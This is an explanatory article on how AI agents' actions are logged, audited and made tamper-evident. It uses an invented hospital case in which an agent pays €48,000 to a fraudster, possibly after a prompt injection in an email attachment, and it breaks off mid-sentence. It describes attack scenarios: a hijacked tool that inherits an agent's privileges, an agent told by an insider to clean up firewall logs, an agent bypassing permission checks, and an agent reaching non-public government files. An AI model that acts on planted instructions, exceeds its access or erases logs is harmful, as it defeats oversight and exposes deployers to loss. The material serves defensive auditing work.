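# Audit trails, procurement clauses and incident response for AI agents

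## AI agents, their controls and the people who need evidence

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and run code, reset passwords and pay invoices. Because agents act on real systems, the organisations that run them usually add controls such as permission checks, approval steps, network limits and monitors. These controls can leave records, which are often the only way for an outsider to find out afterwards what an agent did and who allowed it. Auditors work from these records, buyers try to secure access to them by contract, and incident responders need them within hours.

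### What makes a system an agent

AI agents have no single agreed definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead describes features they share: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. An agent contains a language model with written instructions, often a memory, and a set of tools, which are other programs that can search a database, edit a file or make a payment. To use a tool, the model produces a request (a tool call) that names the tool and its inputs. The software around the model passes the request to the tool, which does the work, so the model cannot make a payment by itself. Many controls apply when the software passes on the request, so many useful records begin there too.

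A chatbot's output goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from four other countries, distinguishes generative AI, which makes content for people to use, from agents, which plan and act through other software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, notes that chatbots often cause harm when a user acts on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. The index includes only systems that can manage at least three tool calls on their own, choose their tools and have write access to a computer. When someone follows a chatbot's bad advice, an investigator can ask that person why, but there may be no such witness to an agent's action.

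Ordinary automation also differs from AI agents in how much of a task the designer fixes beforehand. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) places systems on a continuum from tasks fixed in advance to tasks left open until the system runs. Robotic process automation is near the fixed end. It imitates a person's clicks through a set routine and breaks when the screen layout changes. If such a routine pays the wrong account, an engineer can read the rules and work out why. This is harder with an agent, which may act differently on prompts that look identical, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance. An agent's code and instructions show only what it could have done, so finding out what it did in a particular run requires a record of that run.

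Many business "agents" have less freedom than the word suggests. Most of the enterprise deployments behind *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* were workflows in which a designer had fixed the order of steps and the model filled in some of them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy, the extent to which an agent operates without a user's involvement, as a design choice separate from agency, which has more to do with changing an environment through tools. An agent that can only read files may run unattended all night, while one that can release payments may have to wait for a signature each time. An investigator therefore has to establish how much autonomy and agency an agent had when it acted.

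### An invented example: the hospital payment

In this invented case, a hospital in Ireland uses an agent in its accounts department. The agent's US vendor runs it on another company's model and cloud. The agent reads the accounts inbox, matches invoices to orders, keeps supplier details current and sends payments. An email that appears to come from a regular supplier gives new bank details. The agent updates the supplier's record and pays €48,000 to the new account. The supplier later rings to ask for its money and says it never changed banks.

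At that point nobody at the hospital knows what went wrong. A fraudster may have written a convincing email. The attachment may have held a prompt injection, an instruction planted to redirect an agent that reads it. A clerk may have approved the change without looking, or the vendor may have altered a setting the week before. Each explanation makes a different party responsible for the loss.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a similar hypothetical scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, then alters contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. Because every action runs under a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs "appear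 legitimate", which delays detection.

### The parties

| Party | What it does | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops the AI model and supplies it to others | The company whose model the agent uses |
| Agent vendor | Builds the agent around a model and sells it | The US vendor |
| Cloud host | Runs the computers and storage behind the agent | The same company as the model provider |
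| Tool provider | Supplies a program that the agent calls | The maker of the hospital's accounts software |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work and gives it access to systems | The hospital |
| Affected third party | Bears the consequences without selling or running the agent | The supplier |

"Provider" covers both the model's developer and the vendor, since each supplies an AI model or system to others. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a firm that builds an agent for its own use is both vendor and deployer.

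The split in the hospital case is common. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so most vendors were selling something built on another company's model. The researchers describe an agent that a business configures on a vendor's platform as a joint product that neither side fully sees, because the vendor cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use the platform and the customer cannot inspect the model's behaviour.

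IMDA nonetheless holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do. Its framework is guidance and would not bind an Irish hospital, but this position is a natural starting point because the hospital chose to give the agent access to its payments. The hospital would then have to answer for events it may see only in part. The supplier is in an even worse position because it has no contract with the vendor or the model provider and can tell from its own books only that a payment never came.

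### The main deployment controls

A deployment control is a measure around a running agent that limits, checks or watches its actions. The common ones are these:

- A separate identity gives the agent its own credentials, so that other systems can tell its actions from those of staff.
- A permission check compares a tool call with what the agent may see, use or change.
- An approval step holds an action until a person accepts or refuses it.
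- A guardrail screens what goes into or comes out of the agent for unsafe instructions and breaches of policy.
- A network limit restricts which outside systems the agent can reach.
- A sandbox runs the agent in a closed environment where its mistakes cannot spread.
- A rate limit caps how often the agent can call a tool.
- A monitor watches the agent at work and alerts someone, or another program, to unusual behaviour.
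- A stop mechanism halts the agent and takes it offline.

A written instruction to the agent, such as "never change bank details without asking", is a weak control. IMDA advises organisations to block forbidden tools at the system level, so that the agent cannot call them, rather than rely on telling the model not to use them. A permission check can also provide better evidence, because it is a separate piece of software that allows or refuses a request and can store that decision, with the rule behind it, in an authorisation record. If the only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt, no separate decision took place, and an investigator can only guess from the model's output whether the instruction had any effect.

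### Log, trace and audit trail

People use these three words loosely, especially in vendors' brochures. A log is any stored record of events. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* in its glossary of security terms as a chronological record of system activities. The definition does not require the record to be complete, or protected from the people and programs it describes.

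A trace is the linked sequence of inputs, model outputs and tool calls from one agent run. The idea comes from software engineering. *Traces*, part of the documentation for the open-source monitoring project OpenTelemetry, describes a trace as a set of spans, each covering one unit of work from start to end. All spans in a trace share an identifier, and each span after the first also points to the one that gave rise to it. In the hospital's case, one span might cover reading the email, another the change to the supplier's record and another the payment. Separate logs would show that the bank details changed at 10:14 and that €48,000 left at 10:20, while a trace would also show that both followed from the same email. Spans can come from different services and data centres, so a trace can in principle cross from the vendor's systems into the hospital's if each side passes the identifier along.

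An audit trail has to meet a higher standard. Under NIST's *audit trail* entry, it must be sufficient to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from beginning to result. If organisations that do not fully trust one another are to use the record, a third party must also be able to check its integrity. Another scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance shows why. A malicious insider asks an agent with broad write access to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Recording more detail would not have protected those logs. A tamper-evident record is built so that later changes can be detected, though it may not prevent them.

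Agents on the market vary widely in what they let customers see. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents in the index provided detailed action traces and visible reasoning. Six showed only summarised reasoning, without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only notified customers when they reached a usage limit. These figures come from public documentation up to the end of 2025, so some vendors may record more than they disclose.

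### What auditors, buyers and incident responders need

An auditor wants a verdict that will stand up to challenge. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) breaks the work into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. Context is easy to underrate. A list of completed actions may not show whether a change of bank details went through at the first attempt or on a retry after a refusal.

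An auditor who asks whether an agent complied with a rule can reach three answers: it complied, it broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. Suppose the hospital requires a second person to approve any change of bank details, but the log has no field for approvals. The auditor cannot tell whether anyone broke the rule, no matter how many events the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they fairly call "not a deep result". It means that whoever designed the log decided, perhaps years earlier and without thinking about it, which rules an auditor could check.

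Before any incident occurs, the hospital's procurement officer needs to know what the vendor will record, who will hold the records and for how long, and whether the hospital can get a copy during a dispute. IMDA suggests that organisations ask outside suppliers for security features such as logs of tool calls and access history, and narrow the agent's job if the supplier cannot provide them. The hospital might, for example, let the agent draft payments but not send them. The buyer will seldom find these answers in public documents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in the index.

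An incident responder has less time than either, and first needs to know whether the agent is still running, which credentials it holds, what else it has touched and whom to warn. Working out the cause comes afterwards and requires more material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. According to the paper, public incident databases rarely hold any of this because reporting is voluntary and the most useful items, such as the model's written reasoning, are often sensitive.

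Delays in responding to an incident cause further harm. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on June 18, 2026, and nobody notified Services Australia, the agency concerned, until September 10. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. The same piece proposes a test that any deployer could run this week, which is to pick one consequential action an agent took recently and try to explain it using only existing records.

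### From a control to a decision

Evidence about an agent matters only if a control acts and leaves a record, someone with a reason to ask can obtain that record and trust it, and a decision then changes as a result. For example, a hospital might withdraw one of the agent's permissions, or the vendor might pay compensation.

The sequence can fail at any stage. If the hospital last reviewed the agent's permissions on the day it was installed, perhaps no control acted when the bank details changed. A control can also act without leaving evidence that would convince an outsider. *Right to History* (2026) gives the example of LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, which can pause a run for a person's decision but produces no verifiable history of the pause. The paper concludes that researchers and companies "have built the policy layer but not the evidence layer". Even when a record exists,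 the company that holds it may have no duty to hand it over.

Even a complete and trusted record may change nothing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes this point about incident reports, which reduce risk only if someone analyses the causes and changes a practice. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable, which seems right, but their definition of accountability covers only the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, not any consequence. A correct finding of fault does little for the supplier still waiting for €48,000 until a contract, a court or a regulator attaches a consequence to it.

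Reaching a finding also takes judgement. Suppose the trace shows that a clerk approved the new bank details two seconds after the request appeared. The entry is useful because IMDA treats very short response times as a possible sign that reviewers are tired or trust the system too much. Someone still has to decide whether the fault lies with the clerk, with a hospital that sent one person 300 such requests a day, or with a vendor whose approval screen left out the old account number.

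## What deployment controls record about an agent's actions

A reviewer can question a clerk's two-second approval only if the approval screen recorded when the request appeared and when the clerk answered. Many controls record less, and the same payment can leave a detailed entry in one log and almost nothing in another.

### Identity and permission checks

Under an identity control, an agent presents a credential, such as a key or a short-lived token, when it calls another system. That system decides whether to accept the agent and which account to treat it as. Its log entry records the account, the time and usually the operation, but not who asked the agent to act. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes two more fields. One names the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The other lists the chain of delegation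 in order, so that an auditor can trace a request back to a person even when one agent has passed the work to another.

A permission check takes a proposed tool call and its arguments as input. Nian and colleagues built one such check, Aegis. It extracts the text from the arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the deployer's rules. Then it allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the tool's name, the full arguments, the time, the decision and any output.

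A refusal is easier to interpret if the record includes a reason. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, lists nine codes for refusals, including one for an agent that lacks the required permission and one for an agent whose identity has been revoked. The format also requires software to record a refused decision before the action could have run. The March 2026 version had no such rule, so software could log every payment afterwards and fully comply without providing evidence that a check had ever stopped anything. The August version added the rule after programmers who had built on the March version pointed out the gap. For a payment by a system that EU law classes as high-risk, the format now calls for one entry with the decision before the payment and another with the result afterwards.

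The label that distinguishes these entries is self-reported by the software that writes them. In the sample payment that accompanies the August version, the entry for a sanctions check is labelled as written before the call, yet it includes the call's duration of 145 milliseconds, which could not be measured until the call had finished. This is probably a slip in an illustration, but it shows why an auditor would want a second system's clock to confirm the order of events. In an entry written before the call, "success" means that the agent had permission to proceed, while in one written afterwards it means that the action worked.

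A permission check cannot establish that a rule is sensible. The hospital's €48,000 payment could pass every rule by having a known supplier, a matching invoice and an amount under the limit. The check also does not record actions that bypass it, such as when an agent with command-line access contacts the bank's system directly.

### Human approval

In an approval step, a person decides based on what the screen shows. Sharif's format has a field for human intervention, which records the person's role or pseudonym, the reason, and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. It has no separate entry type for a simple approval like the one the hospital's clerk gave.

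Kühlewind and Birkholz treat an approval as a change in the agent's authority. The log entry gives the permissions before and after, the event that triggered the change and the person responsible. In their example, an agent that could only read a calendar gains the right to write to it once the user agrees. An auditor can put these entries in order to work out what the agent had permission to do at any moment. This helps with approvals that outlast the action that prompted them. If a clerk clicks "always allow for this supplier" on Monday, that click also authorises Thursday's payment. A log that stores only the click, and not the lasting change in permissions, would make Thursday's payment look unapproved.

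It is harder to recover what the clerk saw. Sharif's format has an optional field for a hash of the material sent to the approver, which is a short fingerprint that software computes from the data. An auditor cannot tell from the hash whether the old account number was on the screen, so someone has to keep a copy of the screen. Even a copy does not prove that the clerk read it, and if the clerk rang the supplier to check, there is no record of the call unless the clerk writes it down.

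### Network limits, monitors and shutdown

A network limit allows or blocks a connection based on the address a machine is trying to reach. It usually logs the time, the two machines and perhaps the amount of data. If the connection is encrypted, the log doesn't show what the agent sent, and if several agents share a machine, it may not show which one opened the connection. The hospital's network log would look normal because the fraudulent payment went through the same bank system as the legitimate ones.

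Network logs are still useful because they come from equipment outside the agent's own software. If an agent bypassed the permission check, the logs would still show its traffic, provided that traffic had to pass through the equipment. Sharif applies the same reasoning to audit records generally. An agent that writes its own records could omit or alter some, so the format recommends that a gateway or another separate component write them for any agent whose identity an outside authority has signed.

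An automated monitor checks some or all of the trace, using a set of rules or a second model to decide whether the activity looks wrong. If it does, the monitor stores an alert, typically with a time and a score. Unless the monitor also records the checks that raised no alert, an investigator cannot tell whether it examined a run and passed it or was offline at the time. A score is also hard to interpret later without a record of the monitor's version and the threshold then in force.

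Sharif's format has an optional risk score between 0 and 1, which the agent assigns to its own action. In the sample payment, the score is 0.12. If an email convinced an agent to change a supplier's bank details, the agent would presumably give that action a low score too.

A stop command can come from a person or a monitor. In Sharif's format, the closing entry states what triggered the end of the run, the number of records and how long the run lasted. If an agent stops without writing this entry, the monitoring system should add one that gives a crash as the cause. That could mislead an investigator, because an emergency stop that left the agent no time to write the entry would also be recorded as a crash.

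Activity can continue after the log records a command to stop an agent. A bank may still complete a payment that the agent submitted a second earlier, and any other agent that received part of the work may continue it. The agent's credentials also stay valid until someone revokes them. A responder would want separate entries for the stop command, the agent's last action and the revocation of its credentials.

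### The hospital payment, entry by entry

A useful record of the €48,000 payment would combine several of these controls. All the values below are invented.

| Time | Entry | Example values | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:05 | Identity | Agent ap-agent-07, acting for the accounts department; trigger: new email | Which agent acted, and for whom? |
| 10:12:06 | Configuration | Model version 2026-09; prompt version 31; tools: inbox, supplier records, payments | What exactly was running? |
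| 10:12:09 | Input read | Email 8841 with one PDF attachment; copies stored | What did the agent rely on? |
| 10:13:40 | Authorisation record | Change of bank details, supplier 2210; rule BANK-02, second person needed; held | Which rule applied? |
| 10:13:42 | Approval | Clerk C-14; accepted; copy of the screen stored | Who allowed it, and what could they see? |
| 10:14:00 | Tool call and result | Update supplier 2210; old account ending 3107, new account ending 9925; done | What changed? |
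| 10:19:58 | Authorisation record | Payment of €48,000; rule PAY-05, matching invoice and under €50,000; allowed | Why did nobody have to approve the payment? |
| 10:20:00 | Tool call and result | Pay €48,000 to account ending 9925; bank reference 77-410 | What left the hospital, and where did it go? |

With these entries, the hospital can start to separate the possible explanations for its loss. It can check the stored attachment for a planted instruction. If there is none, the email may simply have been a good forgery. The two-second gap between 10:13:40 and 10:13:42 is a reason to look into the question about the clerk. To find out whether the vendor altered a setting, the hospital would compare prompt version 31 with the one in use a week earlier. The vendor must have kept the text of both, because a version number alone would show only that something changed.

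The amount of detail in each entry matters as much as the number of entries, and Nian and colleagues measure the two separately. Their action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is the share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each recorded action. Suppose the 10:14:00 entry needed five fields (agent, time, supplier, old account and new account) and the vendor's software dropped both account numbers, which the hospital needs. Coverage would still be 100%, but fidelity for that entry would fall to 60%.

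The last entry, a bank reference, shows only that the bank accepted the instruction, as reported by the hospital's side. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each outside service write its own record of the request as it arrived, independently of the agent's account. If the bank's record had a different account number from the agent's, the hospital would know that one of them was wrong.

### How a shared login destroys attribution

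Suppose the vendor had saved time at installation by giving the agent an existing shared service account, svc-accounts, which three clerks and a nightly import script already used. The accounts software's entry for 10:14 would then read "svc-accounts changed bank details, supplier 2210". The entry would be accurate, but it wouldn't show which of the account's five users made the change.

The hospital could try to match the time against the agent's own trace. But the trace would then be the only evidence of what the agent did, and if a clerk was working on supplier records in the same minute, the match would do little to show which of them acted. Later analysis cannot recover the missing name, because the accounts software never received it. The shared login would also hamper the response, since revoking it would lock out the clerks as well as the agent. Letting the agent borrow one clerk's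 personal login is worse, because the agent's actions then appear in the log under that clerk's name, even if the clerk was away at the time.

Kühlewind and Birkholz would rule out long-lived shared keys for signing records. An agent that signs its own records would use a key tied to its own credential, which is normally short-lived. They also suggest that the credential identify its holder as AI-driven, so that the accounts software could tell the agent from a clerk or an ordinary script. These are ordinary measures, but somebody has to set up a new account for every agent, a chore that a shared login avoids.

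### Blocking, recording and the delay

Nian and colleagues agree that blocking bad actions matters a great deal, but argue that records are still needed because someone will want to know why the checkpoint refused an action, what happened after it allowed one, and who overrode it. Some engineers would put most of their effort into blocking and treat records as secondary, since blocking the payment saves the hospital €48,000, which a record alone would not do. Nian and colleagues also reject the hope that better-behaved models will make records unnecessary, since many failures come from tools, outside services and human approvals that change after installation.

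Their more practical reply is that one checkpoint can both control an agent's actions and record them, and they cite Aegis as evidence. In their tests, it worked with 14 toolkits for building agents and blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had selected, including prompt injections and attempts to smuggle out data. It also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the check added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the delay. The same checkpoint produced signed records that an outsider can check for later changes.

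The delay figure is the most persuasive of these results. Checking every call is fast enough to be practical, adding about a sixth of a second to a run with 20 tool calls, though a call held for a person to review waits as long as the person takes. The detection figures are weaker evidence. The 48 attacks were selected rather than randomly sampled, and even a perfect score on a random sample of that size would be compatible with missing about 6% of similar attacks. At 2,000 calls a day, a false alarm rate of 1.2% would mean 24 interruptions, enough that a busy clerk would start clicking through them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they built all the tools in their experiments and have not shown a complete audit of any deployed system.

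A system that can both block and record actions may not do both. Nian and colleagues reviewed two other systems that block actions, AgentSpec and AGrail, and found that both keep a run's history in memory without saving a lasting audit record. When one checkpoint does both jobs, an action that bypasses it is neither blocked nor logged, which is one reason to keep network logs and the bank's own records. The deployer must also decide in advance whether the agent stops or continues unrecorded if the record store goes down. For payments, stopping seems the better default.

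On balance, the reply is convincing because the hospital's payment broke none of the checkpoint's rules. Better blocking of forbidden actions would not have caught the payment, and the hospital would need the record to discover which rule to add.

### The Auditability Card

To make such differences visible to buyers and researchers, Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card. This short disclosure turns the auditor's five questions into questions about a system's records and adds a sixth, about missing logs:

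- Which relevant actions does the system record?
- Which phases of a run does the record cover, including retries and approvals?
- Which policies can a program check against the record?
- How much of the chain of responsibility does the record contain?
- What protects the record from modification?
- What happens if logs are missing or have become separated from the output?

According to its partly completed card, Aegis records full arguments and makes separate entries for allowed, blocked and held calls. The card also discloses that Aegis reliably identifies only the immediate caller, keeps just a partial record of who delegated the work, and has no built-in way to recover from missing logs. A hospital could learn more from these disclosures than from most product brochures. But the card would be voluntary, and a vendor with poor answers has little reason to publish one.

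In another of the paper's experiments, a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accept a model's input without validating it. Because these are security flaws rather than missing records, they are indirect evidence about logging. The researchers argue that software that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence.

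For cases where logs are missing, researchers tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (the word fragments that models produce) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%. This was better than the comparison methods, which reached 4.2% at best, but far too low for assigning blame.

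### Formats proposed at the IETF

If the hospital's vendor, bank and accounts software each keep records in their own format, someone has to convert the records before they can be compared. People have wanted common arrangements for a few years. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues classified the information that people would need to oversee agents and outlined ways to collect it. Nian and colleagues note that this work did not provide a full audit system. In 2026 several engineers took the need for common arrangements to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

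Their proposals are Internet-Drafts, which have no official standing. Anyone can submit one, each version lapses after six months at most, and every draft carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". "Standards Track" on a cover page means that the author hopes the draft will become a standard. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session to form a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026), with support from Birkholz and from Pam Dingle of Microsoft. The IETF declined on July 6. The drafts therefore remain the work of individuals, and a vendor that advertises compliance with one is following a proposal that could change or disappear.

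The most detailed proposals differ mainly over how much content to keep and who should write the record. Sharif defines seven types of event, including tool calls, decisions, delegations and errors, and requires software to store fingerprints of inputs and outputs instead of the raw text. By contrast, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, provide for recording prompts, tool calls, results and, where available, the model's written reasoning. They warn that this reasoning may differ from what produced the action, so an auditor should treat it as a lead to check. They also compared 11 laws, standards and official guides and found that most require automatic recording, precise times and some way to identify who acted, which a buyer could reasonably treat as minimum requirements.

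Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an architecture more than a finished format. The user's system, the agent and each outside service write their own records, and a shared identifier links them. The records cover conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission. Birkholz is an author of both documents, and the conversation format is the architecture's main candidate for dialogue between users and agents, so the two would fit together. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or all the operators collude. They call auditing "inherently post-hoc" and leave blocking outside their scope, whereas Sharif wants the record itself to be evidence that a check took place.

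Three narrower drafts address parts of the problem. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes that the user sign a statement of what the agent may do, and for how long, before the agent acts. This statement would help establish what the user authorised, but not what the agent then did. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) argues that operators can alter logs they control and that an independent party should hold the evidence. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a package of records for regulators to inspect.

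| Draft | Authors' affiliation | Version date | Listed expiry | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | CyberSecAI Ltd | August 19, 2026 | February 19, 2027 | Event records with fingerprints of content |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Ericsson; Fraunhofer SIT | September 7, 2026 | March 11, 2027 | Linked records from users, agents and services |
| Birkholz and colleagues | None listed | August 31, 2026 | Six months at most | Conversations, tool calls and reasoning |
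| Nelson | Authproof | May 19, 2026 | November 20, 2026 | Authorisation signed in advance by the user |
| Emirdag | Not stated | April 2026 | October 15, 2026 | Evidence held by an independent party |
| Sato | MyAuberge K.K. | May 24, 2026 | November 24, 2026 | Audit package for regulators |

### The cost of keeping everything

Records without content take little storage. Sharif estimates that an entry takes between 500 and 2,000 bytes, so an agent that produces 10,000 entries a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes in a year. Compression would shrink that by a factor of five to ten.

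The saving comes from replacing emails and attachments with fingerprints, which limits what an investigator can learn later. The investigator can compute the fingerprint of a suspicious email that is still in the hospital's inbox and confirm that the agent read that exact message. But if someone has deleted the email, the investigator can't recover it from the fingerprint or search the fingerprint for a planted instruction. Sharif's format allows deployers to keep the raw material in a separate, restricted system and link it to the entries. For an agent that handles payments, keeping this material seems close to essential.

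Keeping the content takes more space, especially if the log saves the same text repeatedly. An agent's software often sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. If a run has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation comes to 100,000 tokens, or 0.4 megabytes at roughly four bytes per token. A log that saves every model input in full would hold 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, which is 2.55 million tokens or about 10 megabytes. At 200 runs a day, saving each conversation once would take 80 megabytes a day, while saving every input in full would take 2 gigabytes. Software can avoid most of the excess by saving each new piece once and referring back to it. It must then also record when it shortened or summarised the conversation, or an auditor will assume that the model received text that it never did.

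A hospital could afford the disk space either way, but time can be a tighter constraint. According to Sharif, fingerprinting and signing take about 2 milliseconds per entry, but a timestamp from an outside authority takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so the draft recommends requesting timestamps in batches. It also lets very busy agents process their records in batches. This is hard to reconcile with writing the record before the action, because a crash could erase queued entries for payments that had already gone through.

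A complete log also contains copies of the hospital's correspondence, bank details and any passwords that passed through a tool call, which makes it attractive to thieves and brings it under privacy law. Nian and colleagues recommend selective recording, redaction and encryption to address the objection about cost and intrusion, but they have not shown which of these methods leave enough detail for an audit.

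Selective recording is hard because the hospital can't tell in advance which content will matter. A planted instruction arrives in something the agent reads, and at 10:12 the hospital can't know that email 8841 will matter at 10:20. If it keeps full content only for payments and changes of bank details, and fingerprints for everything the agent merely reads, it won't have the text of the instruction. It would do better to keep everything for a while, then delete the content of runs that changed nothing. It should wait at least as long as a supplier normally takes to notice that a payment is missing.

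## How to tell whether an agent's record is complete and unaltered

The hospital could keep every record for years and still be unable to rely on them. The vendor's software wrote most of the entries about the €48,000 payment, and the vendor may be liable for the loss. Investigators had to work from flawed transcripts in July 2026, so the worry is a practical one. A reliable record has four properties, and a brochure that promises "tamper-proof logs" covers at most the third:

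- Each entry was true when the software wrote it.
- No relevant action is missing.
- Nobody has changed, deleted or reordered entries since.
- An auditor can establish who wrote each entry and when.

Financial auditors have long distinguished occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the books include every event). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the auditing standard ISA 315 makes this distinction. A hash chain, the usual way to protect an agent's log, establishes neither occurrence nor completeness.

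### How a hash chain works

Software computes a fingerprint with a hash function. If one character of the data changes, the fingerprint changes too, and in practice nobody can find two inputs with the same one. A hash chain links the entries of a log with this formula:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)

Here r_i is the entry, h_{i-1} is the fingerprint stored with the previous entry, || joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h_0. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry before it.

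Suppose the log has three entries and someone later changes €48,000 to €4,800. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier 2210, new account ending 9925 | 7a1c | 7a1c |
| 2 | Pay €48,000 (now reads €4,800) | e05b | 93d2 |
| 3 | Run closed | 41f8 | b66e |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at entry 2. The forger could replace e05b with 93d2, but then entry 3 would no longer match, because its fingerprint was computed from e05b. If the forger replaces that fingerprint too, the chain verifies again, and only someone who had kept a copy of 41f8 would notice.

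A chain can also remain verifiable after the operator deletes old, sensitive content. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, computes each fingerprint from the decision and a digest of the content, and stores the content itself encrypted alongside. The hospital could therefore delete the emails from runs that changed nothing and keep proof that the runs took place.

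### What a valid chain can hide

A hash chain protects an entry only after the software writes it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, gave a coding agent's software a hash chain over its own record and then made the software write a false record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

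Records can also be incomplete when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, it rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. The rejected calls never ran, so the records weren't missing any completed actions. But if the hospital's agent had tried to pay the fraudster three times before succeeding, an auditor would want to know about the failed attempts.

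Checking the chain also doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted entries from its end. If entry 3 is the last entry and someone deletes it, entries 1 and 2 still verify, and the run appears to have stopped after entry 2. Whoever controls the whole log can also rewrite it from the first entry and compute a new, valid chain.

### Signatures, timestamps and checkpoints

A digital signature helps establish who wrote an entry. The software signs the entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key can no longer rewrite the log unnoticed. But the vendor has the key, so it can sign a false entry or re-sign a rewritten chain.

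An intruder who takes over the machine may also get the key used to authenticate log entries. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that protects all entries written before the break-in, but not those written afterwards. After authenticating each entry, the software uses a one-way function to derive the next key, so an intruder cannot work backwards to earlier keys. Kelsey later warned on a mailing list that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (quoted in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*).

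The time in an ordinary entry comes from the software's own clock, which its operator can set back. An outside timestamp authority receives the entry's fingerprint, adds the time and signs both. The hospital then knows that the entry existed by that time, so nobody wrote it after the supplier complained, but it still doesn't know when the action happened. The vendor could also get two versions of the log timestamped and later produce the more convenient one.

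Checkpoints make it harder for a vendor to shorten or rewrite its log unnoticed. At regular intervals the vendor sends its latest fingerprint to a party it does not control, which keeps or publishes it. Each fingerprint commits the vendor to every earlier entry, so an altered chain will no longer match. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, describes a system in which auditors challenge the logger to prove that the present log is consistent with the one they saw before. In the May version of their draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed a public append-only log that issues a receipt for each record and cannot show different histories to different auditors.

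Entries added since the last checkpoint are unprotected until the next one goes out, and checkpoints help only if someone compares them with the log. A checkpoint kept on the vendor's server would add little for the hospital, because the hospital would still have to trust the vendor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any log kept within the operator's own systems.

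### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combined these techniques in a prototype and measured their overhead. The recorder stores an event for each action, with much the same details as the hospital's example entries.

The recorder chains these events and groups them into batches, typically of 100. It hashes each batch's fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint, called a Merkle root, remains. To check one event, an auditor needs about seven other fingerprints instead of the whole batch. The recorder then links the batches with R_t = H(M_t || R_{t-1}), where M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, and publishes R_t on a blockchain.

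Each event stays off the blockchain, encrypted with its own key, so the hospital could give the supplier's lawyer the key to one payment without revealing anything about the others.

The researchers tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions and recorded how often a check detected the change:

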